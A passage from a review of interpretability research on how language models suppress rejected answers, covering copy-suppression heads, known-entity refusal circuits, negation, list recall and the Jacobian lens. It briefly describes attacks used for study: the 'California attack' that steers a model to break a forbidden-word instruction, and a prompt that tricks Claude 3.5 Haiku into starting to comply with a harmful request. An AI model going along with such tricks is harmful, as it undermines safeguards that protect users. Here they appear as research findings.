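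Of the 35 components, 28 were attention heads. The ten most important heads gave the forbidden word an average of 20% of their attention, while the remaining heads gave it under 1%. The OV circuits of those ten tended to lower whatever token they attended to. Otherwise, the heads had little in common. The strongest gave 57% of its attention to the forbidden word, while another important head gave it 0.04%. One head outside the 35 attended to the word and suppressed it more strongly than that second head did. Wang and colleagues could not fully explain how any of the heads finds the forbidden word, and concluded that the model uses a collection of messy heuristics.

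The researchers exploited one of these heuristics in what they call the California attack. One suppressing head tended to attend to "California" even when the prompt forbade a different word. With the irrelevant word "floor" forbidden, the model answered the bridge question with "California" 96.3% of the time. When the researchers changed the opening of the instructions to "You are an obedient assistant from California", the probability of "California" fell to 17.7%, and the wrong answer "San Francisco" ranked first. Replacing the output of just the strongest suppressing head with its value from the unaltered prompt made "California" the top answer again, at 37.3%.

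This failure resembles copy suppression because "California" occurs in the prompt, earlier layers predict it, and certain heads reduce that prediction. The suppressing heads also attended more to a forbidden word when it was the right answer, which suggests that they respond to the current prediction as well as to the instruction. But they vary, so it is unlikely that all 28 work like L10H7. The ranking measured only each component's direct effect on the output, so it could have missed earlier components that control the suppressing heads.

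### Suppression by weaker retrieval

A model can also reject an answer without subtracting it. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" after the models had answered the ordinary version correctly. Eight models repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated it 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%.

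In Google's Gemma 3 12B, "not" changed what the later layers retrieved. On successful prompts, one important head gave "Spain" and similar answer-bearing words 8.6% of its attention, down from 36.3% without the negation, so it added less support for "Madrid". Other heads promoted cities in general, and certain MLP neurons promoted a favourite alternative such as "Paris". Restoring the original attention output from the answer-bearing words increased the preference for "Madrid". The negation lowers the logit for "Madrid", as subtraction would, but the mechanism is closer to routing.

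When the model wrongly repeated its answer, the same head's attention fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%. Repetition was more common when the model had been more confident in the original answer. Copy suppression strengthens as its target gains support, but often not enough to offset strong support for the answer. Weak retrieval was not the only problem, since completely removing the selected heads' contributions from the answer-bearing words changed only about 5% of the wrong answers. Doubling the effect of the negation on the selected MLP neurons changed about 41%.

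### Traces of a concept the model avoids

If suppression were winner-take-all, the losing concept should disappear from the network. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for suppressed concepts in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. The title refers to the psychological finding that people told not to think of a white bear may think of it more. The study used 17 concepts in 136 contexts. For example, a model might be asked to describe an arctic environment with the instruction "Do not mention white bear", with a request for a white bear, or with no mention of bears.

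Probes are simple classifiers trained to estimate from a model's activations whether a concept is present. Here they detected a concept most strongly when the prompt asked for it, somewhat less when the prompt forbade it, and much less when the prompt left it out. The order was the same in all three models, even when the prohibition described the concept without naming it. Forbidding a concept therefore left more trace of it than leaving it out, but the models generally did not show the stronger effect seen in humans, in which suppressing a thought makes it more prominent than usual.

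Averaged over all positions, the trace stayed high through most of Llama's layers. This average includes the words of the prohibition, so it may show little more than that the model processed them. At the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token, the trace of a directly named concept peaked at layer 3 and then faded. When the prompt asked for the concept, the trace stayed strong into the later layers. The later layers may therefore weaken a forbidden concept where it could become output, while its representation remains at other positions.

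The responses avoided the forbidden words but were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than responses to prompts that never raised it, by 0.012 on the researchers' similarity measure. For example, models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care. Ramnauth and Scassellati read the activations without changing them, so it remains unknown whether the representation of the concept that remains in the activations causes this similarity, helps the model avoid the word, or does neither.

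## Features that inhibit other features

Copy-suppression heads act on words that already occur in the text. Features can also lower the activity of other features. In the clearest known example, this inhibition determines whether a model answers a question.

### The known-entity circuit

When Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it makes up the answer "pickleball". When a user asks the assistant which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologises and says it can't find a record of him. It answers "Basketball" when asked the same question about Michael Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues compared the attribution graphs for the two questions.

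On the Batkin question, features related to sports push the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. This group is active when the assistant lacks information or disputes the premise of a question, and it leads to openings such as "I apologize". Features that respond to any conversation between a user and the assistant activate the group, so it is on by default. Features for unfamiliar names activate it further, and they also seem to come on by default whenever a name appears.

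On the Jordan question, features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" features, which are inactive or less active than on the Batkin question, and the model answers "Basketball".

A toy version with invented numbers shows how the parts interact. Let $k$ be the activity of the known-entity and known-answer features, $u$ the activity of the unfamiliar-name features, and $c$ the activity of the "can't answer" features:

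$$u = \max(0,\; 2 - k), \qquad c = \max(0,\; 2 + u - k)$$

Each 2 is a default input. Suppose the push towards giving an answer has a strength of 1.5 and the model refuses when $c$ is larger than 1.5.

| Name in the question | $k$ | $u$ | $c$ | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 0 | 2 | 4 | Refuses |
| Half familiar | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Answers, perhaps wrongly |
| Famous | 3 | 0 | 0 | Answers |

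Recognition lowers $c$ twice, once directly and once through $u$, so even moderate recognition can switch the refusal off.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the circuit by steering. When they activated the known-answer and known-entity features on the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited the known-answer features on the Jordan question, it sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question did not make it refuse, which they had not expected. Similarly, in the toy circuit, forcing $u$ up to 2 while $k$ stays at 3 raises $c$ only to 1. Lindsey and colleagues also generally had to steer far beyond the features' normal activity to see an effect. They concluded that the circuit they tested is only part of the mechanism.

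### A default response and the signal that turns it off

The known-entity features inhibit the "can't answer" features through negative edges, and Lindsey and colleagues report no such edges in the other direction. On the Batkin question, nothing in the name activates the known-entity features, so inhibition from the "can't answer" features isn't needed to keep them inactive.

The two sides also get different kinds of input. If basketball and football were competing, both would get input from the model's stored information about Jordan. The "can't answer" features get much of their input from the conversation format, which is the same for every name. Whether they stay on depends mainly on the strength of the opposing signal, so the outcome doesn't require a small lead to grow over several layers. The two possible replies do compete in the output softmax, where "I" and "Basketball" are candidates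 for the same first token, but the inhibition has already happened by then.

The steering results don't rule out a weaker influence in the other direction. An experimenter could look for one by raising the "can't answer" features on the Jordan question and measuring the known-entity features in later layers. The published tests mostly measured how steering affected the model's reply.

### When recognition misfires

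When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave the title of a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

Lindsey and colleagues found that several known-answer and known-entity features from the Jordan question were also active on the Karpathy question, though more weakly, and inhibited the unfamiliar-name and "can't answer" features. Suppressing the known-answer features strongly enough made both inhibited groups more active, and Haiku eventually refused to answer. Activating the same features on the Batson question had the opposite effect, and Haiku made up a paper. Haiku apparently recognised Karpathy's name, which switched off the refusal even though it lacked the answer. It then produced a plausible guess, as it would when completing any sentence.

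If recognising the subject is what turns the refusal off, hallucinations about familiar subjects should be hard to prevent by training. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) supports this. It separates hallucinations that draw on real associations with the subject from those that don't. The researchers trained models to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to hallucinations without such associations, while keeping the correct answers to 1,000 others. The models then refused only 28% of the questions that had led to association-based hallucinations. Training directly on association-based hallucinations raised this to just 33% on new questions. The internal states behind these hallucinations differed from subject to subject, so the models had no common pattern to learn. These results fit Lindsey and colleagues' explanation but don't test it, because the experiment did not look for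 known-entity features.

### Recognition features in Gemma

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They excluded the rest.

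They then used sparse autoencoders to find features that were active on the last token of one group's names but not the other's. For each feature, they calculated

$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}}$$

where each $f$ is the fraction of names in that group on which the feature is active. To find general features, they looked at each feature's worst score across the four types of entity and chose the feature for which this was highest. They chose an unknown-entity feature in the same way, with the sign reversed. The best features were in the middle layers. In the 2B model, the known-entity feature responds to "Michael Jordan" and the unknown-entity feature to "Michael Joordan". The same pair distinguishes the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" from the invented "Turquoise Submarine".

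The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before it was trained to act as an assistant, but their features also affected the assistant version. On 100 questions about unknown entities, strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the 2B assistant refuse almost every time. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly, and removing the unknown-entity direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream reduced them greatly. The removal result is the best evidence that the model normally uses the unknown-entity feature, because strengthening a feature involved adding a vector about twice as long as the residual stream itself. Effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Assistant training seems to have connected refusal to a recognition signal that already existed.

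Ferrando and colleagues also found an effect on retrieval. Certain heads in later layers retrieve facts about an entity from the last token of its name, and they attend to that token more when the entity is known. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature at that token lowered this attention even for known entities, while strengthening the known-entity feature raised it. An "unknown" signal can therefore weaken an answer by reducing the attention used to retrieve it.

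Neither this experiment nor the Haiku one shows known-entity and unknown-entity features inhibiting each other. The two results can't be combined to show it either, because they come from different models and involve different targets. Recognition suppresses refusal in Haiku by acting on other features, while the "unknown" signal suppresses the answer in Gemma by acting on the attention of certain heads.

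Detecting an unknown entity doesn't always lead to refusal. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) identified a direction at layer 25 that perfectly separated made-up entities from real ones but lowered the logits of tokens that begin a refusal. Given "Capital of Norlandia?", the logit lens at that layer assigned about 99% probability to "Nor", a fragment copied from the question. The part of the vector outside the detection direction was typically about 12 times as large as the part along it. Having a recognition feature therefore doesn't guarantee an inhibitory link between recognition and refusal, which depends on the particular trained model.

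### From basketball features to the football logit

A model may have to choose between two answers, such as basketball and football, as well as between an answer and a refusal such as "I apologize". In the graph that Ameisen and colleagues made for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", two main paths lead to the output. One starts from "plays" and "sport" and raises the logits of basketball, football and other sports. The other starts from features for Jordan and other celebrities and activates features related to basketball, which have positive edges to the basketball logit and negative edges to the football logit.

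Suppose the basketball features contribute +1.2 to the basketball logit and −0.4 to the football logit. Together, these edges raise the basketball logit by 1.6 relative to the football logit, which multiplies the odds of basketball over football by about five. This relative change is the same whatever reference point the graph uses.

Logits have no natural zero, so how much of the 1.6 counts as suppression depends on the reference. Even if the graph measures each logit against the vocabulary's average, the negative edge shows only that football's logit falls relative to that average. Other sports would be a stronger reference.

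The edge also ends at a logit, so it doesn't show that the basketball features weaken any football feature, let alone that football features weaken basketball ones. The first path raises the logits for all sports, so the second only has to separate basketball from the rest, which it can do without any active football feature.

Steering experiments broadly confirmed this account. Suppressing the basketball features had a large effect on the basketball logit, as did suppressing the Jordan features or the sport features. Suppressing the Jordan features had less effect on the sport features, and vice versa, as expected if the two paths run in parallel. These results support the claim that the features promote basketball, but they don't isolate the negative edge to football. To isolate it, an experimenter would have to change the basketball features and compare the change in the football logit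 with the change in the logits of tokens that those features hardly affect.

In another graph, some features promote a token that others suppress. Lindsey and colleagues studied a prompt that tricks Haiku into starting to comply with a harmful request. Haiku stops complying at the start of the next sentence, where it writes "However, I cannot". Features for harmful requests combine with features for a new sentence to promote "However". Another cluster of refusal features suppresses "However" and promotes "I", which would begin a direct refusal.

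When the researchers switched off the new-sentence features and held the attention patterns fixed, Haiku mostly stopped using "However" and refused directly. When they also let the attention patterns change, Haiku continued to comply. So the competition between two ways of refusing depends on whether the model refuses at all, which here depended partly on attention. As in the Jordan graph, the evidence is about features that affect a rival word, not about two groups of features that suppress each other.

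### Promotion and suppression in MLP layers

Individual graphs can't show how common suppression is. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, looked for it across thousands of predictions. A neuron's score for a token is its direct contribution to that token's logit, so a negative score means suppression. They ran 2,000 sentences through two models, a 24-layer GPT-2 and WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. At each layer, they took the ten neurons that wrote the longest vectors and compared two kinds of event: the model's final prediction moving into first place and staying there, and the leading token losing first place.

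| Model | Event | Highest score | Mean score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Token takes the lead for good | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2 | Leader loses first place | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |
| WikiLM | Token takes the lead for good | 1.2 | under 0.01 | −0.8 |
| WikiLM | Leader loses first place | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |

The ten neurons' mean contributions to the leaders' scores are close to zero, whereas suppression should have made them negative. This suggests that the leaders mostly lose because other tokens gain more. The lowest scores also support this explanation. In both models, the strongest negative contribution was larger for the tokens that won than for the ones that lost, but the winners were promoted more strongly.

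These results call for some caution because the raw scores, like logits, have no fixed zero point, and ten neurons are a small part of a layer with 4,096. The pattern also failed to hold near the output. In the last two layers of GPT-2 and the last three of WikiLM, some neurons sharply lowered the leading token's score. Geva and colleagues traced such extreme updates to fewer than 2% of the neurons. Many of these promoted rare tokens in general, and they were active mainly on easy predictions, where they seemed not to change the ranking. They seem more likely to be adjusting the model's confidence than eliminating a competing token.

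Promoting other outputs can also effectively reduce an unwanted one. When Geva and colleagues switched on ten GPT-2 neurons that promote words such as "safe" and "thank", toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8% on prompts chosen to provoke them. Blocking a list of banned words reduced them only to 46.9%. But switching on the neurons made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

Later studies mostly agree that promoting the right token contributes more than inhibiting wrong ones. *Failure by Interference* (2025) examined how language models, including GPT-2 Small and the programming model CodeLlama-7B, close nested brackets in code. Some neurons and heads reliably promoted the right token, but none promoted a token only when it was right. They often promoted wrong tokens too, but less strongly, so the right token won, much as the fastest accumulator wins a race.

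*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that models handle a phrase like "not in Europe" both by promoting alternatives and by suppressing "Europe". Attention in the middle layers suppressed words related to the negated concept in just over 30% of examples, but promotion of alternatives was more common and more important. The tokens that features in the MLP layers promoted most strongly were related to the concept, while the tokens they suppressed most were largely uninterpretable.

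*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that no single late MLP layer strongly suppressed the competing answer, although the researchers had expected to find suppression there. They patched MLP outputs between 160 pairs of prompts. The largest effect on the gap between the two answers was 0.131, compared with 0.308 for attention. In the layers that mattered most, patching raised the log-probability of the favoured answer more than it lowered the other's.

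Comparing log-probabilities cannot always distinguish promoting one answer from suppressing its rival. Suppose two answers hold all the probability, the first at 10% and its rival at 90%. Raising the first answer's logit by 1 changes its log-probability by +0.84 and the rival's by −0.16, and lowering the rival's logit by 1 has the same effect. The test does show that no single late MLP layer accounts for the rival's decline.

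The location of suppressing neurons depends on the model's architecture. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) compared the direction each neuron reads with the direction it writes. Enrichment neurons strengthen the direction they detect, and depletion neurons weaken it. Many recent models use gated neurons, in which one signal multiplies another. In these models, enrichment dominates the early and middle layers, and depletion becomes more common in the very last layers. Earlier work on GPT-2, whose neurons have no gates, found depletion mostly in earlier layers. Geva and colleagues' two models also had ungated neurons, so their results may not carry over layer by layer to newer models.

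Promotion might come first because, as *Darkness Visible* (2026) points out, the correct token often doesn't rank high yet in the middle layers, so an MLP layer can help most by raising it. Subtracting a rival is useful mainly once that rival has become a serious candidate.

Suppression can also act earlier, on the recall of a fact. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) studied prompts that contradict what a model has learned. Normally, MLP layers retrieve the stored answer at the words that name an entity. In a text prompt, attention at those words appears to detect the conflict and weaken this retrieval. When the entity appears in an image, the model identifies it more slowly and the suppression is too weak. This inhibition is one-way and acts before the stored answer becomes a strong candidate, so a search for negative contributions to the final logits could easily miss it.

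### Listing answers without repeating them

A model asked to name three cities in China has many correct answers to choose from, but it must not repeat one. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, considered two ways a model could avoid repeats. It could redirect attention so that it never retrieves the answers it has already given, much as the S-inhibition heads turn attention away from a repeated name. Or it could promote every answer each time and then suppress those it has already given.

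They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on three kinds of list, and analysed only the cases in which all three answers were correct:

| List | Subjects | All correct, Llama | All correct, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities in a country | 168 | 122 | 116 |
| Songs by an artist | 2,077 | 261 | 206 |
| Films with an actor | 8,790 | 1,285 | 965 |

They applied the unembedding to the output of every attention and MLP layer at the position just before each answer. Suppose the list is Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou, and the model is about to give the second city. In the middle layers, attention brings in information about China. From the middle to the late layers, the MLPs promote all three cities, including Beijing. From about layer 28 of 32, attention lowers Beijing's logit, and the MLPs promote it less. Before the third city, the same happens to both Beijing and Shanghai. This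 fits the second hypothesis.

MLPs can't look back at earlier words, so Yan and Jia tested where they get the information. They compared MLP outputs with and without attention from the last position to the earlier answers. With that attention intact, late MLP layers gave lower logits to the used answers, which suggests that they amplify a suppression signal from attention. They also gave higher logits to the unused answers. An earlier answer therefore both leads to its own suppression and helps the model recall others like it. Simple mutual inhibition between Beijing and Shanghai would instead have made Shanghai less likely when Beijing was in the text.

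It is less clear whether recall and suppression are separate mechanisms. Yan and Jia counted how often each attention head promoted or suppressed the subject or any of the answers, counting only effects more than one standard deviation from the layer's average. Heads that promoted these tokens more often also tended to suppress them more often, so Yan and Jia suggest the two mechanisms may not be independent. But a head with large outputs would cross both thresholds more often whatever its function, which could produce the same correlation. The study also used a single prompt template for each model and list, and it read the outputs of intermediate layers through the final unembedding, which is not always reliable.

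The suppression explains why the model doesn't repeat Beijing, but not why it names Shanghai before Guangzhou. At the second step, the model has named neither city, and the MLPs promote both. In the last few layers, attention from the final position to itself promotes all three cities, Shanghai the most. The measurements therefore show that the remaining answers are promoted to different degrees, with no sign that Shanghai suppresses Guangzhou.

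## How an ambiguous input settles on one reading across layers

One way to look for winner-take-all dynamics is to give a model an input halfway between two candidates and follow its representation through the layers. If the dynamics are present, the representation should start out mixed and end up close to one candidate. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found this pattern in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It is harder to tell whether the candidates compete or each layer simply treats a mixed input as the nearest familiar one.

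### Blending two countries

A language model normally receives whole tokens, so it never reads a word that is half France and half Japan. Gurnee and colleagues created such words artificially. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the blank with a mixture of two country names. If $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the vectors that the model looks up for the two names, the mixture is

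$$e(\alpha) = \alpha\, e_A + (1-\alpha)\, e_B$$

The study used Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. For each combination of pair and sentence, it varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and recorded the residual stream at the position of the mixed word. Layer numbers run from 0 to 100, so layer 38 is 38% of the way through the model.

To locate a mixture between the two countries, they compared its vector $h(\alpha)$ with the vectors for pure B, $h(0)$, and pure A, $h(1)$, at the same layer and position. The projection share is how far along the line from B to A the mixture lies:

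$$s(\alpha) = \frac{(h(\alpha)-h(0)) \cdot (h(1)-h(0))}{\lVert h(1)-h(0) \rVert^2}$$

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. In the early layers, it rose smoothly with $\alpha$, so a mixture with 30% A was roughly 30% of the way to A. From about layer 38, the share stayed near 0 until $\alpha$ reached a threshold and then jumped to nearly 1. The jump was about equally sharp in all later layers.

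Gurnee and colleagues measured how much $\alpha$ had to increase for the share to go from 10% to 90%. This transition width fell steeply over roughly a fifth of the model's depth, between about layers 21 and 42, rather than in a single step.

### Individual sentences and the J-space

At the most ambiguous mixture for each pair of countries, most individual sentences had shares near 0.5 in the early layers. In the middle and late layers, most had shares close to 0 or 1, so an average of 0.5 in those layers meant that some sentences had settled on one country and some on the other.

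The representation settled fastest in what the study calls the J-space. The J-lens gives each vocabulary token a direction at each layer. Moving the residual stream along that direction makes the model more likely, on average over many texts, to output the token immediately or later. The J-space part of a vector is its best approximation using only a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. This part accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations. About halfway through the model, it had settled on one country in most sentences, while the rest of the vector was often still in between.

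The two clusters of shares are weaker evidence of competition than they might seem, because a sharp switch whose threshold varies slightly between sentences is enough to produce them. A forward pass involves no random choice, so if the same mixture leads to France in one sentence and Japan in another, the difference must come from the sentences. If the threshold is 0.47 in one sentence and 0.53 in another, then at $\alpha = 0.5$ the first settles on A and the second on B.

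### A sharp switch without inhibition

The projection share does not show how strongly the model represents each country. Suppose the two countries have perpendicular directions of equal length, with strengths $a$ and $b$, and that each has strength 1 when it appears alone. Then

$$s = \frac{1 + a - b}{2}$$

A share of 0.5 could mean that both countries are at full strength, both are at half strength, or both are absent. A share near 1 is more informative because it means B must have almost disappeared, unless A is stronger than it would be alone.

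B could disappear without any inhibition from A. Suppose each layer replaces a country's strength $x$ with

$$x' = 3x^2 - 2x^3$$

This function raises strengths between 0.5 and 1 and lowers those between 0 and 0.5. Starting from 60% A and 40% B, it gives:

| Layers applied | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

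Each country's strength depends only on its own previous strength, although the result looks like A's small lead growing and suppressing B. B falls because it started below 0.5. If both countries had started above 0.5, both would have grown. The experiment never tested that case, because adding more of A always meant adding less of B.

Mutual inhibition could also produce the switch, but only if something else, such as later amplification, brought the winner back to full strength. The layered model of inhibition described earlier turns strengths of 0.60 and 0.40 into 0.39 and 0, which is a share of only 0.70.

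A third possibility is that the model retrieves information about whichever country the input most resembles. The early layers have to turn the token "France" into information about France, and they may do the same for any input closer to "France" than to "Japan". This requires comparing the input with both names, but neither country's representation has to weaken the other's. Mixtures also never occur in training, so nothing trains the model to preserve them. Gurnee and colleagues compare their result with earlier work by Janiak and colleagues, who found that middle-layer representations stay nearly constant as the input changes gradually, then switch at sharp boundaries. Gurnee and colleagues call this a winner-take-all structure. The term fits the outcome but doesn't explain what causes the losing reading to fade.

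### Ambiguity in ordinary text

In ordinary text, ambiguity comes from whole words with more than one possible meaning. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects responses to the study from outside researchers invited by Anthropic. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, worked with two colleagues to repeat several of the experiments on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B.

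They found similar groups of layers with less clear boundaries, and some of the same effects, though these were often weaker. Nanda's list of replications does not include the mixed-embedding experiment or the capacity experiments described below. He was convinced by the evidence for the J-space as a kind of working memory, but not by every detail of the study's account of its structure.

Nanda and his colleagues also found that four Chinese tokens, with meanings such as "what does it mean" and "this sentence", often appeared in Qwen's J-lens readout after ambiguous text. For example, they appeared after "the drummer boy marched in line," followed by a line break, which makes ordinary prose look like verse. "Song" or "poem" appeared shortly afterwards. When the researchers added text that made the genre clear, the four tokens were much rarer and the genre appeared earlier.

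Steering the model away from these tokens made it less likely to recognise puns, rhymes and requests for wordplay. Given the pun "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the unmodified model explained the double meaning of "beat", while the steered model praised the nutritional value of eggs. But steering at any one position alone did not work, and removing the tokens' directions had little effect.

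Nanda calls these results preliminary, and steering may simply have damaged the model's processing. If the interpretation is right, though, the model responds to ambiguity with extra processing that identifies the intended reading. The researchers did not track the two meanings of "beat" separately, so the experiment does not show whether either meaning weakened the other.

### What would count as ignition

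Gurnee and colleagues took the idea for the mixed-embedding experiment from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once. Entry into this workspace involves ignition, a sudden, self-amplifying burst of activity about a quarter of a second after a stimulus. Stimuli below the threshold for ignition cause only brief, local activity. A stimulus at the threshold may cause ignition on only some trials.

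The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, read a draft of the study before it included this experiment. In their first response, they wrote that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated" and suggested showing a model the same image at different levels of contrast. If ignition occurs, earlier layers should respond more strongly as contrast increases, while the J-space representation should switch on at a threshold. When the image is shown repeatedly at that threshold, each presentation should produce either a full response or almost none. To test whether concepts compete to enter the J-space, they suggested asking the model to hold two concepts in mind. If they compete, holding one should make it harder for the other to enter.

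After seeing the later results, they accepted that the J-space quickly moves from an ambiguous input to an all-or-none representation of one possibility. They also saw evidence that its capacity is limited, but were unsure whether the limits resemble those in humans.

The mixed-embedding experiment addresses only part of their challenge. It varied the balance between two countries while keeping the total constant, so it did not test whether a single faint concept fails to enter the J-space. The variation at the threshold came from using different sentences, not from repeating the same input. Gurnee and colleagues say they have not identified the mechanism by which a representation enters the J-space.

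### How many concepts are present at once

If concepts compete for a limited space, adding one should push out another. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by giving the model lists of 80 comma-separated words. At each comma, they counted a word as present if it ranked among the top 25 tokens in the J-lens readout at any layer from 38 to 92.

When the words were unrelated, the readout contained only about six of those already read at a time, and only one or two at a single layer. The total of about six stayed the same as the list grew, and older words dropped out. When the words belonged to one category, the readout contained nearly all 80 after the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet read. After just "shark", it contained "whale", "fish" and "ocean". The model therefore seems to represent the category rather than remember each item separately.

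When the category changed, words from the old category quickly left the readout. In a list of eight animals followed by eight colours, colour words dominated after a single colour, and most of the animals had gone. In lists made of four blocks of 20 words, each category stayed in the readout throughout its block and disappeared within a few words of the next block starting. Words within a block stayed in the readout long after the model had read them, so it was the new category that displaced them.

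An animal word can drop out of the readout's top 25 without being inhibited. Colour words may have risen above it while its own score stayed the same. Attention routing could also explain the drop, since attention may stop bringing information about animals to the current position when the list switches to colours.

The study also estimates that about 25 J-lens directions are typically active at once. Dehaene and Naccache point out that many of the tokens are redundant and that the number of separate contents is probably much smaller. But Butlin and colleagues, in the same commentary, note that the J-lens can miss concepts that have no single-token name, so it may underestimate how much the model can hold.

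The lens is also selective in other ways. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, showed that its response to a direction $v$ of length 1 is a product of three quantities:

$$\lVert J v \rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

Here $J$ is the lens matrix, and $a$ is the average size of the effect that a small change along $v$ has on the final layer. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. The factor $\rho_\tau$ is high if the effect is steady across later token positions, and $\rho_c$ is high if it is similar in different contexts. The lens therefore responds weakly to a concept whose effect varies a lot with context, even if the model is using it. Ostrow and colleagues also proved that the directions the lens favours can account for any share of the activation variance, so the J-space's small share does not measure its capacity.

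### Holding two things in mind

Gurnee and colleagues tested competition more directly by giving the model two mental tasks while it copied an unrelated sentence about a painting. In one version, it had to concentrate on citrus fruits and farm animals. In another, it had to concentrate on one concept and work out $3^2 - 2$. They measured how often one task's content was among the ten highest-ranked J-lens tokens at positions where the other task's content was too. For comparison, they calculated the same frequency from separate prompts that each gave only one task.

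| Tasks | Both given together | Separate prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| One concept and arithmetic | 0.09 | 0.29 |

Two concepts were active at the same token almost as often as they would be if neither affected the other. For example, fruit words and animal words both ranked highly at one token in the word "crookedly". This is evidence against a general rule that only one concept can be active at a time.

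A concept and an arithmetic answer rarely shared a token. In one example, the concept appeared in "crookedly" and the answer at the next word, "on". The arithmetic answer also reached the top five somewhere in the response in only 72% of trials, down from 95% when arithmetic was the only mental task. That decline may explain part of the difference in the table, but probably not all of it.

This result is closer to the interference that Dehaene and Naccache proposed looking for. Inhibition could explain it, but so could the model working on the tasks at different positions, or both tasks needing the same components.

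One J-space experiment shows a concept's representation helping to suppress that same concept. The researchers gave the model 63 descriptions that implied a concept without naming it. For example, croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower implied France. They then asked the model to name either the country described or a different one.

Removing the J-lens direction for "France" from layers 38 to 54 had little effect on the model's ability to name France, but it made the model about five times as likely to name France when instructed to avoid the implied concept. Removing the direction from layers 75 to 92 instead made the model less likely to name France under both instructions. The model therefore seems to use an early representation of France to avoid saying "France". As in copy suppression, this depends on the candidate's own representation and doesn't require inhibition from another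 country's representation.

### The top token settles first

The experiments above follow concepts, but the output tokens also settle at different layers. In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to every layer of GPT-2 XL. For each place in the final token ranking, they found the layer after which the token in that place stopped changing. They analysed 60,000 tokens from news articles, using only cases where the top token settled within the first 85% of the layers.

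On average, the top token settled first, then the second, and so on through the fifth. An image classifier showed the same order, and a speech recognition model showed it for the first three places. Even a GPT-2 XL with random weights showed it for the first four places, though less strongly than the trained model.

Lioubashevski and colleagues suggest that the model settles each place in the ranking in order, as a separate task. Given a single layer's vector, a simple classifier identified which place the model was settling with 91% accuracy, compared with 20% by chance.

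They also moved vectors between positions in the same text. In one example, the model predicted "artist" at two positions, but the prediction settled at layer 25 at the first and layer 40 at the second. They took the first position's vector from layer 25 and fed it into layer 26 at the second position, and "artist" remained the top prediction from then on. The transfer often worked with vectors from the settling layer or later, but almost never with earlier ones.

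The researchers interpret this as a switch that makes the model keep the top token and move on. But they replaced the entire vector, including whatever lead "artist" already had over other tokens. That lead could explain the result without any separate switch. They acknowledge they do not know which components keep a settled token in place.

The order may have simpler causes. When a new token takes first place, the old leader usually falls to second, so second place can't easily settle before first. The gaps between tokens also tend to be smaller further down the ranking. If the highest scores follow an exponential distribution, the average gap between places $k$ and $k+1$ is proportional to $1/k$, so the gap between first and second averages twice the gap between second and third. If each layer changes the scores by similar amounts, lower places will keep changing after first place has settled.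 Neither explanation depends on anything the model has learned, which fits the result for the untrained network.

An untrained network has learned no inhibitory connections but settles its top tokens in much the same order, so the late settling of runners-up is not evidence that the winner suppresses them. When GPT-2 XL's top token was wrong, its second choice was right 32% of the time if that choice had settled at least seven layers before the output, and 17% of the time if it settled only at the last layer. Some of this difference may arise because easier predictions tend to settle earlier. Still, winner-take-all dynamics that completely suppressed every runner-up would leave no useful ranking among them.

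Weaker suppression is still possible, because rankings do not show how strong each candidate is. If a late layer lowered every runner-up by three logits, the winner would gain probability, but every token would keep its rank and appear to settle at the same layer as before.

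## Rhyme planning and candidates held in parallel

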